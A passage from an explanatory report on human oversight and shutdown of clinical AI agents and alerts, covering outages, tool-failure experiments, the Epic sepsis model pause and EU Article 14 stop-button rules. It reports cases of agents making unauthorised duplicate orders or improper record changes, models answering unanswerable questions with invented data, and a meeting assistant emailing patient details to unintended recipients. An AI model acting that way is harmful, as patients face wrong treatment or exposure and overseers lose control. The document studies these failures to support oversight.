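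A recall dated 2 December 2026 covers a similar fault in the app for Abbott's Lingo glucose sensor, which can lose its connection to the sensor and not reconnect (Recall Atlas, *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)*, 2026).

The FDA notice on t:slim X2 pumps with faulty speakers advised users of Dexcom sensors to use the phone app as a second source of alarms. The app helps unless its alarms fail on the same night as the pump's, as they would if the phone were on "do not disturb".

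### What a conversational agent could borrow

Several of these rules would also work for agents outside insulin delivery. A prescription agent could have a fixed limit on how long it keeps acting when new information stops arriving. Its software could start only when nurses are staffing the inbox that receives its cases if it stops. Those cases should move to the inbox even if nobody notices an alert. A clinic could test this arrangement by turning the agent off on an ordinary afternoon and timing how long staff take to pick up its cases.

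The measurable state is much harder to copy. A glucose sensor produces one number every five minutes, and a missing number is obvious. In the lisinopril example, the medication list was out of date but looked complete, so a timer would never have gone off. Sensors can also give wrong readings, but the wearer can check one against a drop of blood in under a minute. There is no comparable test for whether somebody is having a stroke or is about to harm themselves.

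A conversational agent also rarely has a known safe dose to fall back on. The man's 0.9 units an hour was in his settings before anything went wrong. For a prescription renewal, the closest equivalent might be a few days' supply at the last confirmed dose, similar to the emergency refills Utah pharmacists can already dispense. If a cardiologist had since halved the dose, a few days at the old dose would still be a mistake, but a far smaller one than a 90-day prescription.

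When a woman writes to a chatbot at 2 a.m. that she wants to die, it has no preset reply that is safe in the way an insulin system's default is. Ending the chat leaves her alone, and continuing it may make things worse. The closest thing to a default is giving her a crisis number.

Pump wearers are also better prepared to take over. Tandem requires training before anyone starts on the pump, and wearers learn to recognise their symptoms and to carry a meter and spare insulin. Someone who messages a clinic's agent twice a year has had no such training, so the agent's fallback has to work for a patient who may not realise anything has failed.

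## When the network, the model or the record lookup fails

Most AI health agents depend on more than one machine, unlike an insulin pump that runs its own algorithm. The model usually runs on a technology company's servers, the patient's record is in a separate database, and escalated cases reach the nurse over a network. A failure in any of these can leave a patient without the agent, the right information or a person to turn to.

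### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Technicians couldn't repair them over the internet and had to go to each machine, which took some organisations days.

Nobody in the United States routinely monitors whether hospitals' computer systems are working. But a team in San Diego had been scanning hospitals' internet connections for signs of ransomware attacks, so it had measurements from before, during and after the outage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the scans. Every three hours, the team probed hospitals' internet addresses and counted how many responded. It recorded a disruption when the count was at least two standard deviations from its normal level over the previous two weeks.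 Every two and a half hours, it also tested the connections through which outside software reads patient records, which an outside vendor's AI agent would typically use.

Researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Record connections stopped responding at 52 health organisations, which run 299 hospitals, and took a median of 5.1 hours to recover. In address scans, 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, and 8% took more than 48 hours.

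The researchers tried to identify what 1,098 of the disrupted services did. More than half were unrelated to care or impossible to identify. Another 239 were patient-facing, including fetal monitors, systems for viewing scans and portals where staff read patient records. A further 169 supported hospital operations. Some of these are important for oversight, including on-call schedules, which tell staff whom to page, and networked printers, which a hospital needs if its fallback is printed paper forms.

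These figures were measured from outside, so a hospital whose record connection didn't respond may still have had working records inside the building. Scans a few hours apart also can't show how long a short outage lasted. The study covered only organisations that use record software from Epic, had more difficulty measuring cloud-hosted systems, and has no data on patient outcomes. According to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), some hospitals delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures, and some local emergency call centres were down. If an agent had correctly told a stroke patient to call the emergency number that day, the patient might not have got through in some places.

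### An error, an empty result and a wrong result

A dead connection is at least easy for software to detect. Suppose the clinic's agent from the earlier example queries the pharmacy database for a newer prescription before renewing the woman's lisinopril at 20 mg. That lookup can fail in three ways.

It may return an error message, such as "service unavailable". The software then has a clear sign that it has no answer.

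A record lookup may return an empty result. This could mean that no newer prescription exists, that the database lists the patient under a former surname, or that the agent wrote the search incorrectly. A single malformed search term can silently return nothing, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), which concerns the common standard for exchanging health records.

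A record lookup may also return an outdated or wrong result that looks normal, such as last year's dose or a prescription for another patient with the same name.

| What the lookup returns | Halt and pass the case to a person | Continue with a warning | Continue as if nothing happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Safe while the patient has tablets left | Safe only if somebody checks the dose before she takes it | Unsafe |
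| Empty result | Safe, but sends some sound renewals to the nurses | Safe only if somebody checks the dose before she takes it | Unsafe unless the agent has confirmed that the search worked |
| Outdated or wrong result | Safe, but nothing prompts the agent to halt unless it checks dates and identity | Useful if the warning gives the age of the record | Unsafe, and the likeliest outcome |

Halting is the best default for a renewal because the woman has five days' supply and a nurse can phone the pharmacy in the morning. It is less safe for a patient who took the last tablet today, so the agent should include the number of tablets left when it passes on the case. Warnings often achieve less than their designers hope. If the agent only tells the patient that it couldn't check her pharmacy records, it leaves her to do the check, and she may not know why it matters.

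Empty search results need their own rule, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't have one. One simple test is to search for a record that must exist. The woman already has a lisinopril prescription, so a working search should return at least that one. If it returns nothing, the agent should treat the result as an error.

Misreading an empty value is also dangerous outside medicine. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in February 2026, a cleanup program at the internet company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. The program withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses and caused a six-hour outage.

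Wrong results from a record lookup are the hardest to guard against. The agent can check that the name and date of birth match, look at the date of the latest entry, and ask the patient to read the dose off the bottle. These checks could still miss a cardiologist's letter that the clinic had stored as a scanned image.

### Experiments with broken tools and missing records

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested how clinical agents behave when their tools fail. The agents worked through 255 tasks in a simulated record system, 60 of which required a change to the record. The researchers then introduced faults, such as service errors, outdated values and another patient's test results. An agent succeeded only if it gave the right answer, made any required change and made no improper changes.

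The team tested nine set-ups of small open models. Each set-up failed in 32% to 68% of the runs with a fault, counting only tasks it could complete when everything worked. These figures don't predict a failure rate in a hospital, because stronger models would probably recover more often and the researchers chose how often each fault occurred.

The most instructive fault was a timeout, in which the agent submitted an entry to the record and was told that the outcome was unknown. In the 60 cases where the entry had gone through, one model, Qwen3-8B, created five duplicates without a retry rule and 51 when the researchers added an ordinary rule to retry after a failure. Such a rule is harmless for searches, but for orders it could give a patient the same drug twice. After a timeout on an order, the agent should first check the record for the order, and pass the case to a person if it can't tell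 what happened.

The researchers also compared two remedies. In one, they gave the agent a checklist for verifying the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each change. In the other, a separate layer of software called MedGuard carried out such checks itself. These are the success rates for three of the four models, with faults present:

| Model | No remedy | Checklist | MedGuard |
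|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

The checklist helped only one of the three models. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the data didn't show a clear advantage for MedGuard over the checklist.

MedGuard did not make every agent safer, though. In the main test, Llama left the record in a forbidden state in 174 of 202 runs with MedGuard, compared with 125 of 202 without it. MedGuard also depends on new entries appearing in the record immediately. When the researchers delayed their appearance, all four models failed all 60 cases. Real hospital systems may well have such delays, and Zhan and colleagues don't consider MedGuard ready to authorise clinical actions without human oversight.

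*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on a less obvious problem, in which the lookup works but the record doesn't contain what the question assumes. It used pairs of nearly identical questions about real hospital records, one answerable and one not. One unanswerable question asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The patient had received insulin at nine, but the high potassium result came at ten, so the right response was that no such dose existed. An agent that didn't check the order of events would report the nine o'clock dose.

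Seven large models answered 62.2% of the answerable questions correctly on average, but handled only 37.9% of the unanswerable ones correctly. On medication questions, GPT-5.4 scored 63.2% when there was an answer and 53.8% when there wasn't, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 58.5% to 22.6%. The scoring was strict because an agent had to show from the record why there was no answer. Some of the failures were therefore refusals without adequate support, which would be much less dangerous than an invented dose. Newer models may do better.

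Adding instructions to check the evidence changed the large models' scores on unanswerable questions by −0.5 to +6.1 percentage points. Training a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on such questions raised its score from 5.9% to 62.6%, higher than any of the seven large models. A clinic choosing an agent should probably give little weight to a vendor's assurance that the agent is instructed to double-check. It would learn more by disconnecting the pharmacy database in a test and watching what the agent does.

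### Why three reliable parts can be missing for 140 hours a year

Suppose an agent needs a model that is up 99.9% of the time, a record lookup that is up 99.5% of the time and an on-call service that is up 99% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of time in which all three work is

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.984

The remaining 1.6% of the year's 8,760 hours is about 140 hours, or nearly six days.

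The on-call service accounts for most of the downtime. It is unavailable for about 88 hours a year, compared with 44 for the lookup and 9 for the model. A perfect model would therefore save the clinic fewer than nine hours, while halving the on-call service's downtime would save about 44. In this example, the clinic would do better to pay for a second nurse on the rota than for a more reliable model.

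Some of the 140 hours are more dangerous than others. When the model is down, the agent does nothing, and patients can see that it isn't working. But for about 87 hours a year, the model and the lookup both work while the on-call service doesn't. The agent keeps talking to patients and correctly identifies the ones who need a person, but no one answers. During those hours, the agent should immediately tell patients that no clinician is available and where else to go. It should also stop taking any action that relies on someone being there to correct it.

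### When the agent and the person fail together

If the failures are independent, it is very rare for a patient to have neither the agent nor a person. The agent is unavailable about 0.6% of the time, because of either the model or the lookup, and the on-call service 1% of the time. Both are down together for

0.006 × 0.01 × 8,760 ≈ 0.5 hours a year

That half hour is far too optimistic if the agent and the on-call service share a supplier. Many hospitals discovered this on 12 November 2026, when much of Microsoft 365 failed for about 24 hours. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden defect in servers that handle traffic for its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved onto the same servers, and American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but the defect caused the servers to stop responding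 when it occurred.

The same incident disrupted email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. A hospital might easily regard Copilot as an agent, and the other two as a way to reach staff and a backup. Copilot is a general office assistant, but a clinical agent that relied on the same servers would have been just as exposed. England's National Health Service (NHS) had agreed earlier in the year to roll out Copilot to half a million clinicians and support staff, according to Lowden and Pye (2026), in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*.

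During the Microsoft outage, British pharmacies had trouble reaching GP practices and some patients because they couldn't get into NHS email, Marshall (2026) reported in *Pharmacies around the country affected by Microsoft outage*. Almost all NHS trusts lost email, some staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans, according to openDemocracy (2026). But Unity Health Toronto, a Canadian hospital network, said the loss of email hadn't affected patient care, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026).

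Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee that their systems will fail independently. ABC News also reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the Microsoft outage had affected some of its services. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut power to a Google data centre in London and disrupted cloud services for about six hours. Haranas lists hospitals, banks and courts among those affected. A model, a record database and a paging app from three different companies could all have been running in that region.

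One 24-hour outage of both the agent and the on-call service lasts about 46 times as long as the half hour a year that both are expected to be down. Even once a decade, such an outage would add an average of 2.4 hours a year. Shared causes can also reduce the total time that some part of the chain is down while increasing the time that both the agent and the on-call service are down. If the model and the lookup failed only when the on-call service was already down, the clinic would be without the full chain for 88 hours a year instead of 140, but patients would have neither the agent nor a nurse for about 50 of those 88 hours.

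An agent that is still running can also lose its means of alerting people. *Email stopped for a day* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a faulty dosing system put too much chlorine into a hotel pool in Germany during the Microsoft outage. The monitoring system detected the problem and emailed a warning, but the email never arrived, and five people went to hospital. Like parents during the Dexcom outage, the staff had no reason to suspect a problem.

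A clinic can guard against this by having the agent wait for an acknowledgement. If a nurse doesn't confirm an urgent case within, say, two minutes, the software phones a second person over a different network and tells the patient that nobody has answered yet. The software should also send a test message every few minutes, and an alarm at the nurses' desk should go off when one doesn't arrive. The alarm has to work without the network, so a cheap box with a light and a buzzer might be better than another app.

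### Whether staff can take over

Most outage plans assume that people will do the agent's work until it returns. In the earlier queue example, the agent handled 600 conversations an hour and four nurses could handle 40 escalated cases an hour. If the agent fails, all 600 patients an hour need a nurse. After six hours, the nurses have answered 240 of 3,600 patients.

Many of the other patients could safely wait until the next day, but somebody has to find the ones who can't. No clinic will keep sixty nurses in reserve for this, so the fallback has to sort patients without a model. A fixed page could list the signs of an emergency, give the number to call and ask a few yes-or-no questions. The nurses would then start with the patients who answered yes. The page is much cruder than an agent, but it can run on a separate server and the clinic can prepare it in an afternoon.

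Hospitals also tend to be badly prepared to work without their usual systems. Tully and colleagues cite earlier research that links downtime to a higher likelihood of medical error. Routine use of AI could make downtime harder to manage if staff lose skills they no longer practise.

The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without AI. This let the researchers compare how well doctors did without AI before and after they got used to it.

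Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reported. If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

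The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. Random assignment applied only after the AI arrived, so the key comparison is between two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The decline was also steeper at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

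Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth rather than lost any skill. In that case, their detection rate might recover after a few days without it. That would help a hospital facing a month without AI, but the recovery would come too late in a six-hour outage. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test them all repeatedly without it until any difference disappeared.

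It is also uncertain how far the result applies to nurses who supervise an agent. The Polish doctors were still doing colonoscopies themselves, with and without AI, so they had more practice than a nurse who no longer handles routine requests. A nurse who sees only the 5% of conversations that an agent escalates may stay good at unusual cases but lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. One precaution is to have each nurse work a few shifts a month without the agent. These shifts give up some of the time the agent was meant to save, but they let the clinic find out whether nurses have become slow or unsure while it can still turn the agent back on.

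## A sepsis alarm that a nurse refused and a hospital switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment is critical. Many hospitals therefore run software that scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts the staff. The software only gives alerts, which puts it at A1 on the A0 to A4 scale. But hospitals often attach a protocol to the alert, which can then lead to treatment almost as directly as a doctor's order.

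### A nurse in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to follow such a protocol a few years ago, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. He was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to put the patient in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

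Hart then examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys weren't working properly, so a large amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. He said so, but the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart believes the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case. Doctors cautiously give fluids to some dialysis patients with sepsis, so nobody can know what would have happened. But the physician chose the treatment that avoided the risk Hart had pointed out.

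### The right to refuse and the power to change the treatment

Officially, staff could override the alert. The hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams.

Hart had the information, skill and willingness to intervene, which are among the conditions Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight. But he had no authority over the charge nurse, so he could keep the fluids from the patient only by refusing an instruction. Her blood pressure would still have been dangerously low, and nurses in his position normally can't prescribe dopamine to raise it. A physician who could cancel the fluids and order a replacement happened to be nearby. If no doctor had been within earshot, Hart might have had to choose between giving a treatment he thought dangerous and giving none.

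The charge nurse's insistence looks like automation bias, but there was also good reason for it. Sepsis needs fast treatment, and a charge nurse who wrongly waives the protocol will find that decision hard to defend.

Most patients with probable sepsis and very low blood pressure need fluids quickly, so letting nurses ignore alerts whenever they have doubts would be a mistake. Under a better rule, a specific objection would pause the disputed step and bring a doctor to the bedside within a few minutes. The hospital could also add a question about dialysis to the protocol, which would protect patients whose nurses don't notice the catheter.

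Nurses who can dismiss any single alert may still have no say over how many they get. Reducing that number requires someone to change or stop the system itself. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser said that care teams make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools.

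### Michigan's pause in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). That spring, nurses reported that the number of alerts had become untenable. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, the company that also sells the record software in many US hospitals. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and the hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, as Piatek explains in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

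The hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision. Its chair co-wrote a letter about the case to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The letter attributes the false alerts to dataset shift, in which a model gets worse because its patients no longer resemble those in the data used to build it. Fever had been a useful clue to bacterial sepsis, but in April 2020 many patients had a fever because of a virus.

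Wong's team counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used the same threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first COVID-19 case | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| First, starting with that case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
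| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Fifth | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Sixth | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward with too few people to check them.

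Michigan paused the alarm in about the fourth week after the first COVID-19 patient. The researchers count from that patient, not from the nurses' first complaint, so their figures don't show how quickly the committee acted once it knew of the problem.

An automatic check on the share of patients with an alert could have prompted a committee to ask questions one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. That share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the eight weeks before the first case, then reached 10.6% in the second week. The total number of alerts didn't leave its usual range until the third week, because the wards were emptying at the same time. The rise in the share is easier to see in hindsight and in figures pooled from 24 hospitals. At a single hospital the share would vary more and the check would sometimes go off for no reason, but looking into it would take somebody only an hour.

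Pausing a good sepsis alert could lead to deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and associates alert systems with a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Hospitals that install an alert often improve their sepsis care in other ways too, so the alerts may not account for the whole reduction. The result also covers many different systems in emergency departments, and how much the pause harmed Michigan's patients depends on how good this model was.

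### How accurate the model was, and what replaced it

The model did not perform well even before the pandemic. A validation study published in 2021 covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. It therefore caught 843 cases among about 6,900 hospitalisations with alerts, or roughly one in eight.

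A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 50%. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63% after removing alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Later work suggested that the model was partly picking up on whether patients had already received tests or treatment (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024), by which time clinicians already suspect sepsis.

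The validation came out more than a year after the pause, so the committee had acted on the number of alerts, not on these results. Nurses notice when they get too many alerts, but they have no similar way to notice the patients a model misses, because those patients don't trigger an alert. A hospital that relies on complaints will probably hear about needless alerts long before it hears about missed patients.

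Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They compared the two versions at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
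|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, but about three quarters or more of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. At Michigan, the figure was 87%. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches about 42% of all cases there.

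The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copies another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few.

In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 of its model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. Epic also says studies in clinical settings found that its model improved outcomes, which Wong and Currey's study wasn't designed to test.

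Finlayson and colleagues wrote that Michigan's committee had decommissioned the model, but all four health systems in the 2026 study were using version 1 for live alerts until they switched, which Michigan did in November 2024. So at some point the hospital resumed alerts from a model that its own researchers had found to miss two thirds of cases. It may have had good reasons, such as a different threshold or a better way of handling the alerts, but turning a model back on should require at least as much evidence as turning it off.

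### How quickly someone has to answer

A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it before staff would have noticed the problem themselves. Wong and Currey's team measured this margin by comparing the time of the alert with the time of the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis. The median margin was 7.1 hours at Michigan and 1.4 hours at Emory.

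At Emory, a quarter of the correct alerts came no more than 36 minutes ahead of the clinicians. Answering one of those alerts after forty minutes would not have helped the patient. At Michigan, three quarters of the correct alerts came at least 2.4 hours ahead, so a forty-minute delay would usually still have left time to act early. A sensible target for response time therefore depends on the hospital, and staff need to know their hospital's target.

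Nurses at UC Davis Health in California asked for such a target and didn't get a clear one, according to Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there. In 2023, the hospital began using BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful. Managers had said the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, but Beebe pointed out that those three signs change late in a stroke, when "you'd be kind of dying." Even an immediate response to such an alert would therefore come too late.

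False alarms slow the response partly by taking up time. Suppose one nurse checks all of a hospital's sepsis alerts, each check takes ten minutes on average, and three alerts arrive per hour. The queue model from the escalation example, with a single nurse, gives a mean wait of ten minutes before the check begins. If the number of alerts rises by 43%, as it did in 2020, to 4.29 an hour, the nurse is busy 71.5% of the time and the mean wait is

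0.715 / (6 − 4.29) hours ≈ 25 minutes

These numbers are invented, and on most wards each nurse checks their own patients instead of working through one queue. But the effect is similar wherever the same people must answer more alerts.

The other cause is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after too many false ones. If seven of every eight alerts are false, it is fairly reasonable for a nurse to finish giving another patient's medicine before checking the next alert. Telling nurses to hurry won't change that for long. The 2026 study simulated blocking repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct was still low.

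A hospital can measure response times from the alert software's logs. *Validation is not enough* notes that confirmed sepsis diagnoses take days or weeks to arrive, whereas logs can show when staff acknowledged an alert and how long they took to act. Well before anyone could recalculate the model's accuracy, a rise in the typical response time from ten minutes to thirty would be a sign that nurses were overloaded or had stopped trusting the model.

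### What a hospital needs before it can switch off a model

At Michigan, the nurses' complaints reached people with the authority to pause the alerts. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that feedback from clinical users may not always reach those who can change a system. It adds that responsibility for monitoring the system may be spread across several departments. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls such gaps an "accountability vacuum" and uses the Epic model as one of four examples.

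The first step is to give one named person on duty the authority to pause the alerts immediately, because a committee can't meet at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The committee should then review that decision and decide whether the model stays off.

The owner needs information from both the software and the staff. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that governance teams monitor a model's accuracy, make it easy for clinicians to report problems, and tell them what was done in response. Automatic monitoring can pick up changes that no single nurse would see. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested a system that compares patient data over a rolling 14-day window, using data that included the start of the pandemic. Two weeks may be fast enough to catch a gradual change in patients, but it would be far too slow for an agent that starts sending wrong prescriptions overnight.

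It also helps to agree on thresholds before a crisis. For example, a hospital might review the model if the share of patients with an alert rises 50% above normal, and pause it if the share doubles, unless the committee decides otherwise. Since the usual share is 9%, the review would begin at 13.5% and the pause at 18%. In the 24-hospital figures, the share passed the first limit in the third week and the second in the fourth, about when Michigan paused its alerts. By this standard the committee's timing was reasonable, but with a rule it would not have had to wait for complaints. The hospital would need a separate limit for missed cases, which it could check by reviewing a sample of sepsis patients each month.

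The switch should hide the alerts while the model keeps calculating scores in the background. The four health systems did this with version 1 after they moved to version 2. The background scores let a committee see when the alert rate has returned to normal, without bothering the nurses. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends that institutions be able to go back to an earlier version, which helps when an update caused the problem.

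Finally, a hospital that switches off a model needs another way to monitor patients. UC Davis already had one, because it had kept its existing monitors running alongside BioButton. It dropped the device after about a year, saying that the alerts offered no clear advantage over those monitors. A hospital that switches off a sepsis model could return to earlier, simpler rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate, or have nurses screen patients at set times. These methods are cruder, but staff can also use them during an outage.

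This last requirement may be the hardest to meet once a model has been in use for years. Wong and Currey's team would have preferred to test both versions without sending alerts, but the hospitals depended on the model for patient care. A hospital that can't do without its alerts for a planned study is unlikely to cope well when it has to switch them off without warning.

### What hospitals have in place

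The best-known American guidance covers who is responsible for AI and how it is monitored better than it covers how to stop it. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* comes from the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, which announced it on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). Under the guidance, hospitals should name someone with technical expertise to lead their use of AI, decide who monitors each tool, and check tools more often if they influence clinical decisions. Staff should have a way to report errors to leadership and the vendor, and hospitals should share safety events confidentially with an independent organisation.

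The guidance's sections on governance and monitoring don't specify when to suspend a tool or who may do it. That is understandable in a first, high-level document for hospitals of every size, but those are the things a nurse with forty false alerts most needs to know. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification based on this work, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

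*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government survey, reports that 71% of hospitals used AI in 2024 to predict such things as a patient's risk of getting worse. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know whether anyone checked their models, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know, a ward nurse probably doesn't know whom to call about a model.

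Three quarters of the hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter held four groups accountable. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where several independent layers of checks are considered good practice. Several groups can catch more problems than one. But the survey asked who evaluates models, not who can stop them, and four groups that each expect another to act could easily be slower to stop a model than one person who can switch it off.

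*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so the claim is hard to check. Yesil also concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, which is more than the finding supports, because researchers often write up a deployment soon after launch and may not describe arrangements that do exist.

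The review and the government survey can both be right, because a hospital can monitor a model without giving nurses and doctors a regular way to report what they see. For example, its data team may recalculate the model's accuracy every quarter, which would count as monitoring in the survey. The review is best read as a reason to ask hospitals whether they have such a reporting channel, not as an estimate of how many lack one.

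A hospital also can't switch off agents it doesn't know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from IT. Imprivata, the company behind the survey, sells digital security, so it benefits from alarming numbers. But there are real examples. In 2024, an AI meeting assistant from Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

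## The stop button in European and American law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to appoint those people. Neither duty applies yet, and neither article sets a time limit for stopping a system. In the United States, the federal rules depend mostly on whether software counts as a medical device, and the main guidance for hospitals doesn't settle who may suspend an AI tool.

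### What Article 14 requires

The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists what the people who oversee a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
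- (b) stay aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state"

The provider must make this possible, either by building measures into the system or specifying ones for the deployer to carry out. These measures must match the system's risk and autonomy, so an agent that sends prescriptions needs stronger ones than a program that only displays test results.

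Clause (a) might have protected the woman on lisinopril, because a nurse who knows that the agent can't read scanned letters can check them for patients who see outside specialists. Clause (b) probably achieves less, since bad advice seems to have misled even some of the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

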